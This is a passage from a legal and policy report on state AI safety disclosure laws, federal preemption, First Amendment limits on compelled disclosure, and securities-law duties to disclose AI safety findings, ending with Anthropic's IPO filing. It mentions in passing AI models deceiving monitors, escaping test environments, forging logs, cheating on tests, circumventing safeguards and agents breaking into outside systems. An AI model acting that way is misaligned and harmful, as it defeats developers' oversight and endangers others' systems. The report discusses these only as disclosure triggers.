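The draft's effect on SB 53 would depend on what counts as "development". The internal-use summaries and much of the safety framework concern how a company builds and tests its models, so the draft would probably suspend those requirements. California could argue that transparency reports regulate deployment, because a developer must publish one only when it releases a model. A court might not accept that distinction, since the reports mostly describe tests done during development.

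In September, Senate negotiators were working on a second draft of an AI bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Supporters of the state laws might accept the override if the federal duties were strong. But a duty of care does not by itself require a company to tell the public what it found, so a bill could regulate conduct more strictly than SB 53 and still reduce disclosure.

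Neither proposal has become law. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats are set to control both chambers of the next Congress. That probably makes it harder to pass a bill that blocks state laws and puts little in their place. A compromise is still possible, as Trahan's work on the June draft shows.

### When a federal report can replace a state report

The states have also planned for federal rules that they would accept voluntarily. In the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, this takes several steps:

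1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to comply by following the federal document.
3. As long as the developer follows it, California treats the developer as meeting the state's incident-reporting duty. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.
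4. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

New York and Illinois have similar clauses. Each state decides whether a federal rule is good enough, so none of the clauses transfers power to Washington. They cover only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 would be unlikely to qualify because it has no reporting provisions. If a later version included reporting standards, a state could designate it even though it was voluntary. Any developer that then chose to follow it would be bound by it under state law.

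CISA's planned rule on cyber incidents would probably not qualify either. Its proposed deadline matches New York's, but it would not cover a model that deceives its developer.

### Can a state make a company publish its opinion of a risk?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. How hard a law is to defend depends mostly on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech. Under that test, the government must show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest.

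The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Many lower courts have since accepted government interests other than preventing deception.

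*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this test. California had required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion was controversial. The Court also rejected a second notice, for unlicensed centers, partly because California had shown only a hypothetical harm.

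In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a law requiring social media companies to report on their content policies to the state. The court held that California probably could not make them explain whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because those answers would reveal the companies' opinions on contested political questions.

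A catastrophic risk assessment contains both facts and opinions. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks is a fact about its own product, so *Zauderer* should cover it. A conclusion that the model is unlikely to contribute to mass deaths is a prediction. Under *NIFLA*, a developer could argue that the danger of AI escaping human control is too disputed to be "uncontroversial". Under *X Corp.*, it could add that deciding which risks are acceptable is a value judgment, like deciding what counts as hate speech.

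A climate ruling from November 9, 2026 strengthens the developers' argument. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel considered two California laws, SB 253 on greenhouse gas emissions and SB 261 on climate-related financial risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment:

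- **Emissions from suppliers and customers.** The data concern what third parties do, and companies would often have to rely on estimates.
- **Climate-risk reports.** Companies would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and make value judgments about how climate change should influence their business.

An AI risk assessment can have both features. Testers first measure what a model can do, which resembles measuring a factory's emissions. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, they must then predict whether criminals would get hold of the model, whether it would help them enough to succeed, and how well others would defend themselves.

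| What the developer must disclose | Fact or opinion? | Likely First Amendment risk for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and intended uses | Fact | Low |
| Results of capability tests | Mostly fact | Fairly low |
| Confidential report of a critical safety incident | Facts, plus a judgment that the incident qualifies | Fairly low |
| Safety framework | Facts about company policy, plus views on what risk is acceptable | Uncertain |
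| Conclusion about catastrophic risk | Mostly prediction | Highest |

The states could answer that their laws leave the opinions to the companies, since each developer sets its own thresholds and may publish a conclusion that the risk is negligible. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court as saying that emissions reports "function like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal a risk to investors' returns. A report that a model can break into corporate networks is closer to an ordinary product warning. The states can also point to the public's interest in preventing mass deaths, which is as strong as any government interest.

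Even a strong state interest would not save a poorly tailored law under strict scrutiny. The panel in the climate case thought California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead of requiring climate-risk reports. Developers could make the same argument, since they were publishing system cards before any law required them. The states would reply that voluntary disclosure fails with the companies that have the most to hide. The selective disclosures of 2026 give them better evidence than California had in the climate case.

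A court might therefore uphold the duty to publish test results but strike down the duty to publish conclusions about catastrophic risk. It would then have to decide whether the rest of the law could remain in force. In the climate case, the appeals court sent that question back to the trial judge, and WilmerHale warns that the valid emissions rules could be struck down along with the invalid ones.

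The ruling has limits as a precedent. It was preliminary, one judge dissented in part, and the full court or the Supreme Court could still review it. The panel also did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied. Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind the federal courts in New York and Illinois.

The bans on misleading statements are safer from a First Amendment challenge than the duties to publish, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, announced in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), relies on older laws that would still apply after a ruling against SB 53.

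### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The closest test of a state AI disclosure law so far is xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) saw the complaint as a preview of constitutional arguments in later cases.

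The law lists 12 topics, such as the sources of the data and whether the developer bought or licensed them. xAI argues that this is compelled speech subject to strict scrutiny. It also says the law is too vague and that forcing the company to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual, high-level descriptions of a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

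On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

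A win for xAI would hurt SB 53 more than a loss would help it. If California can't make developers disclose basic facts about their training data, its requirement that they disclose test results would be in serious doubt. If California wins, a developer could still argue that forecasting a catastrophe is different from describing a dataset. The outcome could also depend on which legal standard the court applies. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting a relaxed standard for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, according to its page *xAI v. Bonta*.

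xAI's other claims would be weaker against SB 53. Developers may redact trade secrets under that law, so it is harder to argue that the state has taken them. SB 53 does contain some vague terms, such as "deceptive techniques", but courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal laws.

### Are the states regulating beyond their borders?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that state laws may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than their local benefits justify. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, is the basis for arguing that one state should not set rules for AI models sold nationwide.

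*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Supreme Court held that a law isn't automatically invalid because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. A majority also rejected the claim that the costs to the national industry outweighed the benefits in California, though its members gave different reasons.

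The AI laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and publishing a report costs a large developer far less than rebuilding barns costs a pork producer. The states' differing requirements are inconvenient but do not conflict. For example, a company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours. The climate plaintiffs also brought a Commerce Clause claim, but the district court narrowed their case to free speech, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements*.

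A challenge to the internal-use summaries would be more likely to succeed. Suppose a company builds a model in San Francisco and uses it only internally there. If Illinois demanded a summary of that model's risks because the company sells other models in Chicago, the company could argue that Illinois was regulating conduct in California. California's pork law applied only to meat sold in California, and the *Ross* opinion distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. Illinois could answer that if the model escaped the company's control, it could attack computers in Chicago. New York's RAISE Act is less exposed to this challenge because it covers only models with some connection to the state.

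## When must investors be told?

Securities law would still apply to AI developers even if Congress or a court overturned the state AI laws. It protects people who buy and sell shares, so it covers a test result only when the result matters to them. A private developer that isn't selling shares may not have to tell investors about a result, even one that alarms its own engineers. A company that is selling shares, or whose shares trade on an exchange, has to compare the result with what it has already told investors.

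### When silence is lawful

The main federal securities fraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also prohibits omitting a material fact if that makes the speaker's other statements misleading. It does not require a company to publish every important fact it knows. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in a footnote to *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5."

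Langevoort (2025) criticizes the origin of this principle. The Court took it from an insider-trading case, *Chiarella v. United States*, and applied it to corporate disclosure in a footnote in *Basic* that did not affect the outcome. The criticism has little practical effect now, because the Court repeated the principle unanimously in 2024.

A duty to speak can arise in several ways:

- A securities rule requires a particular filing, such as an annual report.
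- The company has said something that would mislead investors without the missing fact.
- The company or its insiders are trading its shares. They must disclose the material facts they know or stay out of the market.

An executive who learns that the company's main model deceives its monitors cannot sell company shares until that finding is public, if the finding is material.

Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made but later became misleading. For example, a developer might tell investors in March that none of its models can break into a well-defended network, and a test in August might show that one can. Some federal appeals courts recognize a narrow duty to update, while the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has rejected one. If the developer repeats the claim in September, it has made a new false statement, whether or not it had a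 duty to update the first one.

The footnote in *Basic* also treats "no comment" as equivalent to silence. A spokesperson can usually refuse to say whether a model escaped from its test environment, but cannot falsely deny that it did.

### What counts as material?

The Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders needed to know before voting on a sale of their company's assets. Under the Court's test, quoted in Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact an investor might have considered important, because companies would then flood shareholders with trivia.

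The total mix of information includes what investors already know. If several developers have published system cards showing that their models can break into corporate networks, one more such result may change the mix very little. The first such result would be harder to dismiss as immaterial.

Many safety findings concern events that may never happen, and *Basic* explains how to treat them. Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering, which later offered $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. The company argued that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that courts must weigh both the probability of an event and its likely magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole.

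A test result might suggest that a model could help someone attack a power grid, after which the developer would face lawsuits and lose customers. If the result implies a 2% chance of a $20 billion loss, the expected loss is 0.02 × $20 billion, or $400 million. How much that matters depends on the size of the company.

| Value of the company | Expected loss as a share of value | Full loss as a share of value |
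|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2% | 100% |
| $200 billion | 0.2% | 10% |
| $1 trillion | 0.04% | 2% |

The result is very likely material to the smallest company because it shows a 1-in-50 chance of ruin. It is probably immaterial to the largest, based on these figures alone. Lawyers could argue either way about the company worth $200 billion. Judges do not simply multiply the probability by the size of the loss, and many investors would care more about a small chance of ruin than about a certain loss of $400 million.

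The calculation also depends on what investors already assumed. If they assumed a 1.5% chance of the loss, the test result raises the expected loss by only $100 million. The 2% is also a guess. An estimate of 0.2% gives an expected loss of $40 million, and an estimate of 10% gives $2 billion. A company that wants to stay silent can often find a defensible estimate low enough to justify that.

Lost sales are easier to estimate than the cost of a catastrophe. In June 2026, an export-control letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days. A developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, half of it from the withdrawn models, would lose about $1.8 billion in sales over that period if its customers did not switch to its other products. A hacking test result could therefore matter to an investor even if a disaster is very unlikely, since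 officials may react to it.

A capability finding can also be good for shareholders, because a model that finds software flaws better than any competing model may sell well. Materiality covers facts that would raise the share price as well as those that would lower it.

In *Basic*, the Court also held that a company's need for secrecy does not affect whether a fact is material, though it may affect whether the company has a duty to disclose it. A developer's worry that publishing a finding would help attackers may be a good reason to withhold technical details, but it does not make the finding unimportant to investors.

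### Drug side effects as a precedent for safety tests

A model might cheat in 3 of 1,000 test runs, which may be too few to show statistically whether it cheats more often than the previous model. The closest Supreme Court precedent for statistically inconclusive evidence is *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a cold remedy.

Zicam products brought in about 70% of Matrixx's revenue, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action*. The company received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell, and shareholders sued because it had not disclosed those reports to them. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material.

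The Court unanimously rejected that argument. Doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so investors may reasonably do so too. As Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* explains, a court must consider the source, content and context of the reports. For an AI developer, that could mean:

- **Source.** A finding by the UK AI Security Institute would carry more weight than an anonymous user's complaint.
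- **Content.** A model that forges security logs is more worrying than one that exaggerates how well it did a task, even if both do so equally rarely.
- **Context.** The same finding matters more when it concerns the product that earns most of the company's revenue, or when the company has told investors the opposite.

Matrixx had done the last of these. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright-Line Test for Materiality* says that the company's press release suggested studies had confirmed that Zicam did not cause loss of smell, when the company had conducted no studies of the question. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it said its tests found no deception but had never tested for it.

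The decision does not require companies to publish every bad report. As BioCentury's *Matrixx Initiatives pharmaceuticals news* (2011) notes, the Court also emphasized that securities law does not require them to disclose all material information.

Developers can also distinguish safety tests from the Zicam reports, which came from users who said they had lost their sense of smell after using the product normally. AI testers often switch off a model's safeguards and give it tasks that few customers would, so a company can argue that a bad result reveals little about the product it sells. That argument weakens when a model does the same thing to a real target, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

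### Pure omissions and half-truths

Investors may be unable to sue a company for omitting a fact, even a material one. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) involved a Macquarie subsidiary that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%.

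Moab Partners, an investor, argued that an SEC rule had required Macquarie to discuss the limit and that its failure to do so was fraud. The Court disagreed. The part of Rule 10b-5 that Moab relied on prohibits half-truths, which the Court described as statements that give "the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifications. It does not cover a pure omission, in which the company says nothing on the subject. The SEC can still penalize a company for leaving out information that SEC rules require. The Court did not decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes, can cover a pure omission.

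A shareholder suing an AI developer under this part of the rule must therefore identify a statement that was misleading because it left out the test result. "We released a new model in June" would not be enough, since it implies nothing about safety. "Our new model did not try to reach outside systems in our June tests" would be a half-truth if the company knew the model had done so in May. Courts usually treat a phrase such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague for investors to rely on.

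Most AI developers make far more public statements about safety than Macquarie made about sulfur. Rule 10b-5 also covers statements outside SEC filings, so a system card, blog post or interview can be the basis for a claim if it would influence investors. State AI laws add to this legal risk because they require risk summaries, which give shareholders specific statements to check. If a company leaves a failed deception test out of its system card, its shareholders might sue over the same omission that the California Attorney General could penalize.

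### Warning of a risk that has already occurred

Public companies must describe the main risks of investing in them in the "risk factors" section of their filings. Lawyers tend to write these as possibilities, such as "our models could evade our controls". The Ninth Circuit has held that such a warning can mislead investors if the event has already happened.

It applied this reasoning to Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021. In 2018 Google had discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had let outside apps see private user data. It fixed the bug and found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. According to the shareholders' complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then said in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October. The court let the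 shareholders' suit go ahead, and Alphabet later agreed to settle it for $350 million.

The facts resemble an AI safety finding in that Google had found a weakness in its own product before it knew of any victim. So an AI developer could not safely assume that a risk remains hypothetical until a model hurts someone.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business". Facebook employees had noticed in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, was receiving vast amounts of user data. The lower court had ruled for Facebook because Cambridge Analytica's misconduct was already public when Facebook issued the warnings. The appeals court said that approach overlooked "the reality of what Facebook knew", according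 to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit* (2023).

The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it without a ruling, so the Ninth Circuit's decision stands. On February 27, 2026, the trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the risk-factor claim proceed (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026). Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge answered that annual and quarterly reports exist to inform the market.

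To prove fraud under Rule 10b-5, investors must show not only a false statement but also that the defendant intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss. In the Facebook case, shareholders sued over a spokesperson's statement that an internal investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. The claim failed on the intent requirement because the courts held that the shareholders had not adequately alleged that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica was still using data it had promised to delete.

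A chief executive who never reads the safety team's reports may still be liable. The February ruling describes a person as deliberately reckless if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a material fact is missing and could get it without extraordinary effort, but don't. An executive who knows that a damaging test report exists, but doesn't read it before signing a reassuring annual report, may meet that description.

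Kocinski (2025), in *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures*, calls the Ninth Circuit's approach to risk factors an outlier and notes that the appeals courts remain divided. Rubens, Kramer and Liu (2025) argue that risk factors look only to the future and that reasonable investors do not take them as statements about the past. The U.S. Department of Justice took the opposite view in its Supreme Court brief, saying that a warning can falsely imply that the risk has not materialized. The government's view is more convincing when the warning is specific. An investor who reads that a company's models "could" break into other companies would assume that none had. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so they have good reason to follow its approach even if they might also be sued elsewhere.

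It can still be hard to decide whether an AI risk has "occurred". A test in which a model deceived its developers arguably counts if the company had warned that its models could do this, but plainly does not if the company had warned only that they could cause mass casualties. Companies may prefer to warn of the larger harm and not mention the test, but a court could find this misleading if the test showed that the larger harm was much more likely.

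Conventus Law advises companies to update their risk factors so that they don't describe an event as hypothetical if it is happening or has happened. An AI developer could write that its models "have bypassed restrictions in some tests and may do so again". This gives investors the important fact without explaining how the models did it.

### Which filing would include a safety finding?

A company with publicly traded shares files an annual report on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and reports on Form 8-K when certain events occur.

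| Disclosure | When it is due | When a safety finding belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | In the annual report, with material changes in quarterly reports | The finding makes investing in the company materially riskier |
| Management's discussion | In annual and quarterly reports | The finding is reasonably likely to affect revenue or income materially |
| Cybersecurity report on Form 8-K | Four business days after the company decides an incident is material | The finding involves a material breach of the company's own systems |
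| Public announcement under Regulation FD | At the same time as an intentional private disclosure, or promptly after an accidental one | The company has told selected investors or analysts something material |

In the **management's discussion** section of a report, executives explain the company's results and any known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a lower bar than "more likely than not", but a remote possibility does not meet it. This differs from the balancing test in *Basic*. The 2% chance of a $20 billion loss might be material to a $20 billion company and still not belong in this section, because the loss is too unlikely. The company might have to include it in its risk factors instead.

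A finding is more likely to require disclosure if it has already changed the company's plans. If a developer has postponed its next model by two quarters because it cannot control the model, lower sales may be reasonably likely even if a catastrophe is not.

The cybersecurity report must cover the nature, scope and timing of a material incident and its likely effect on the company's finances, as Merken and Scarcella explain. The company has four days to report from when it decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers it. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay, so it cannot postpone the deadline by leaving the question open. It may delay the report if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

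The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized event that endangers the company's own information systems or the data in them. A successful attack on a mock network in an authorized test would not qualify. If a public company's AI agents broke into another company, the break-in would not by itself qualify as an incident for the company whose agents did it, but the victim might have to report it if its shares are publicly traded. If agents took over part of their own developer's research network, the developer might have to report that. The SEC has said that an accidental event can qualify.

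The clearest case is the theft of a model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets. Such a theft from a public company would usually be material, and the company would have to tell investors within days of deciding that it was. Shareholders could therefore learn of a theft that the developer need not report under the state AI laws because nobody was hurt.

**Selective disclosure.** Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") prohibits public companies from giving material information to favored investors before everyone else. It applies when senior officials, or other staff who regularly speak to investors, share such information with brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If they share it deliberately, the company must publish it at the same time. If they share it by mistake, the company must publish it within 24 hours of a senior official learning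 of the mistake, or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

Regulation FD doesn't require a company to publish a finding it has kept private. It also doesn't apply when the listener owes the company a duty of confidence or has agreed to keep the information secret. A publicly traded developer could therefore brief a government tester or an outside lawyer without making the information public. It would need more care with a large shareholder that also supplies its computing power, since a conversation about engineering could reveal something that affects the share price. A confidentiality agreement would normally exempt that conversation from the rule.

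### Why a capability finding seldom requires an immediate filing

Form 8-K lists events that a public company must report promptly, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a top executive. Discovering that an AI model has a dangerous capability is not on the list. A company that discovers one in a test can usually wait for its next quarterly report, and can leave the finding out of that report if it is not material and the company's earlier statements remain accurate.

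Stock exchanges add a separate duty to disclose. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq expect listed companies to release material news promptly, though both allow some delay for legitimate business reasons. Investors generally cannot sue over a violation. The exchange could halt trading or, in a serious case, delist the company's shares, but only if it learned of the undisclosed news.

A finding can still lead to an 8-K indirectly. The company might report it voluntarily so that its executives can discuss it with investors. Or the test result might lead the company to cancel a major contract or write down an asset, and that business consequence would create the duty to file.

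### Changes the SEC proposed in 2026

The SEC spent much of 2026 trying to reduce the burden on public companies. WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026) lists proposals to simplify public offerings, relax reporting for some companies and rescind the Biden administration's climate disclosure rules. The proposal most relevant to safety findings, made on May 5, would let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, call it potentially the most significant change to periodic reporting since 1970.

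A company whose financial year ends in December normally files its second-quarter report in early August and its third-quarter report in early November. If it made a material finding in mid-August, investors would read about it in November under the current rules. Under the proposal, they might have to wait for the annual report in February. The fraud rule and the four-day cybersecurity reporting rule would still apply in the meantime.

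Risk factors may change too. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins and Jim Moloney, who directs the division that reviews company filings, consider them too long and defensive, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*. One idea is to publish a standard list of baseline risks that companies would not have to repeat. Another is a safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability for disclosures that meet certain conditions. A broad safe harbor could weaken the Ninth Circuit's approach by protecting companies that describe past events as hypothetical. A narrow one might encourage companies to describe real incidents plainly by giving them less reason to add generic warnings.

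In November the SEC also proposed shorter disclosures on executive pay. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), this proposal and many of the agency's other recent ones were not yet final rules. None of the proposals described here would require companies to disclose AI safety findings.

### Private companies

A company that has never sold shares to the public usually files no annual or quarterly reports, and Regulation FD and the cybersecurity rule do not apply to it. Rule 10b-5 still applies, because it covers the purchase or sale of "any security". That includes shares sold to a venture capital fund and, in most cases, shares or options that employees receive as pay.

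The best-known example is Theranos, a private blood-testing company that raised more than $700 million. In 2018 the SEC charged the company and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with exaggerating what its machines could do, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Theranos misled its investors about how well its tests worked, as well as about its accounts.

An undisclosed finding is most dangerous for a private AI developer during a fundraising round, when investors ask detailed questions and the company answers them in presentations, documents and contracts. If the company tells a fund that its containment measures have never failed, but it discovered the previous week that a model had escaped, the statement is false. If the fund never asks and the company says nothing related, its silence may be a pure omission. Large investors can protect themselves by requiring the company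 to guarantee in the contract that it has disclosed any serious safety incident.

A developer that buys shares back from its employees is trading with its own shareholders, so it must disclose the material facts or wait. For example, it might know that an unreleased model is far better than anything on the market. Employees outside the project who sold at the current price would lose out if the news later raised the share price.

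Investors in private companies also have a harder time proving fraud. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court let public shareholders rely on a presumption that the market price reflects a company's public statements, so each investor did not have to prove they had read them. That presumption requires a well-developed market, so a fund that buys private shares normally has to show that it relied on the misleading statement.

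### The SEC's cases over AI claims

SEC enforcement over AI has so far concentrated on companies that claimed to have better technology than they did, a practice known as "AI washing". Several cases show how it applies the ordinary fraud rules:

- **Delphia and Global Predictions.** In March 2024 these two investment advisers agreed to pay $400,000 in total. The SEC said Delphia had claimed to use machine learning on its clients' data to guide investments when it did not, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.
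- **Presto Automation.** In January 2025 the SEC found that this restaurant technology company, which had traded on Nasdaq, had misled investors about an AI system for taking drive-through orders. The company said the system eliminated the need for staff to take orders, but most orders needed human help. Presto settled without a fine, partly because of its cooperation and its poor finances.
- **Nate.** In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of this private shopping app, Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere did most of them by hand.

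None of these companies hid a dangerous ability or a failed safety test, but the same legal theory would easily extend to such cases. A developer that says its monitoring catches every attempt by a model to escape, when its engineers know otherwise, is exaggerating its technology much as Presto did. A developer that hides how powerful a model has become is understating its technology. That may be harder to present as investor fraud, because investors might have paid more had they known. The SEC would probably need to show that the hidden ability hurt the company's prospects, for example by making government restrictions likely.

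The SEC's top enforcement official has said that the agency's lawyers are also watching for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*. This scrutiny could affect companies that deploy a frontier model, such as banks or hospital chains, as well as its developer. For instance, a bank that tells shareholders it checks all automated lending decisions would need to know whether its AI agent has been getting around the checks.

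### Going public

Investors get their strongest protection when a company first offers shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with risk factors, a management discussion and audited accounts. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 then makes the company liable if the document contains a false statement of material fact or omits a material fact that the rules required. This liability applies to Anthropic's S-1.

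Investors face two fewer obstacles under Section 11 than under Rule 10b-5. They don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them, and they can sue over a pure omission if the rules required the company to disclose the missing information. In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court cited the difference in wording on omissions as a reason to read Rule 10b-5 more narrowly. An AI developer that leaves a material escape out of its S-1 cannot defend itself by showing that its executives honestly thought the event was unimportant.

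Directors who served at the time, and the banks that sell the shares, can also be liable. Unlike the company, they have a defense if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate. This gives banks their own reason to ask for safety test results, and directors a reason to check whether the answers are complete.

Damages depend mainly on how far the share price falls. Suppose an investor pays $100 a share in the offering, the press reveals an undisclosed escape, and the investor sells at $70. The starting point for damages is $30 a share. If the company proves that $10 of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the investor recovers $20 a share. An investor who bought later on the exchange must also show that the shares were issued under that registration statement, which can be difficult if other shares were already trading.

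The company must keep its S-1 accurate until the SEC declares it effective, shortly before the first sale. If a safety test produces a material result after the company has published the S-1 but before it takes effect, the company must amend it. A developer that tests new models every week may need its safety staff to report to the lawyers handling the offering throughout this period.

The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if it omits important facts about what the company knew or how it reached that view. A reasonable investor who read "We believe our safeguards are adequate" would think the company had tested them. If it had not, or if an outside evaluator had just defeated them, the company could be liable even though its executives believed the statement.

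Federal law also protects many forecasts by established public companies if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs) from that protection. A developer therefore cannot rely on it when predicting in the S-1 for its IPO that its next model will be safe enough to release on schedule.

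## What have AI developers told investors so far?

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its S-1 is the best evidence so far of what the investor rules lead a frontier developer to disclose. It includes several capability and alignment findings that would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents under state law. It is also so long that few buyers could have read all the warnings.

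Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 registration statement on June 1, published the S-1 on October 26 and amended it on November 2. The SEC declared it effective on November 18. That day, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that this was the largest IPO ever, ahead of SpaceX's.

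Liability under Section 11 depends on what the registration statement said when it took effect on November 18. If an undisclosed fact later lowered the share price by a dollar, investors could claim up to $980 million. The SEC does not guarantee that the contents are accurate, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

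### What has happened and what might

In the Ninth Circuit, a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility, so Anthropic's lawyers had to distinguish past events from possible ones. They mostly did. For example, Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The other examples below come from *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026).

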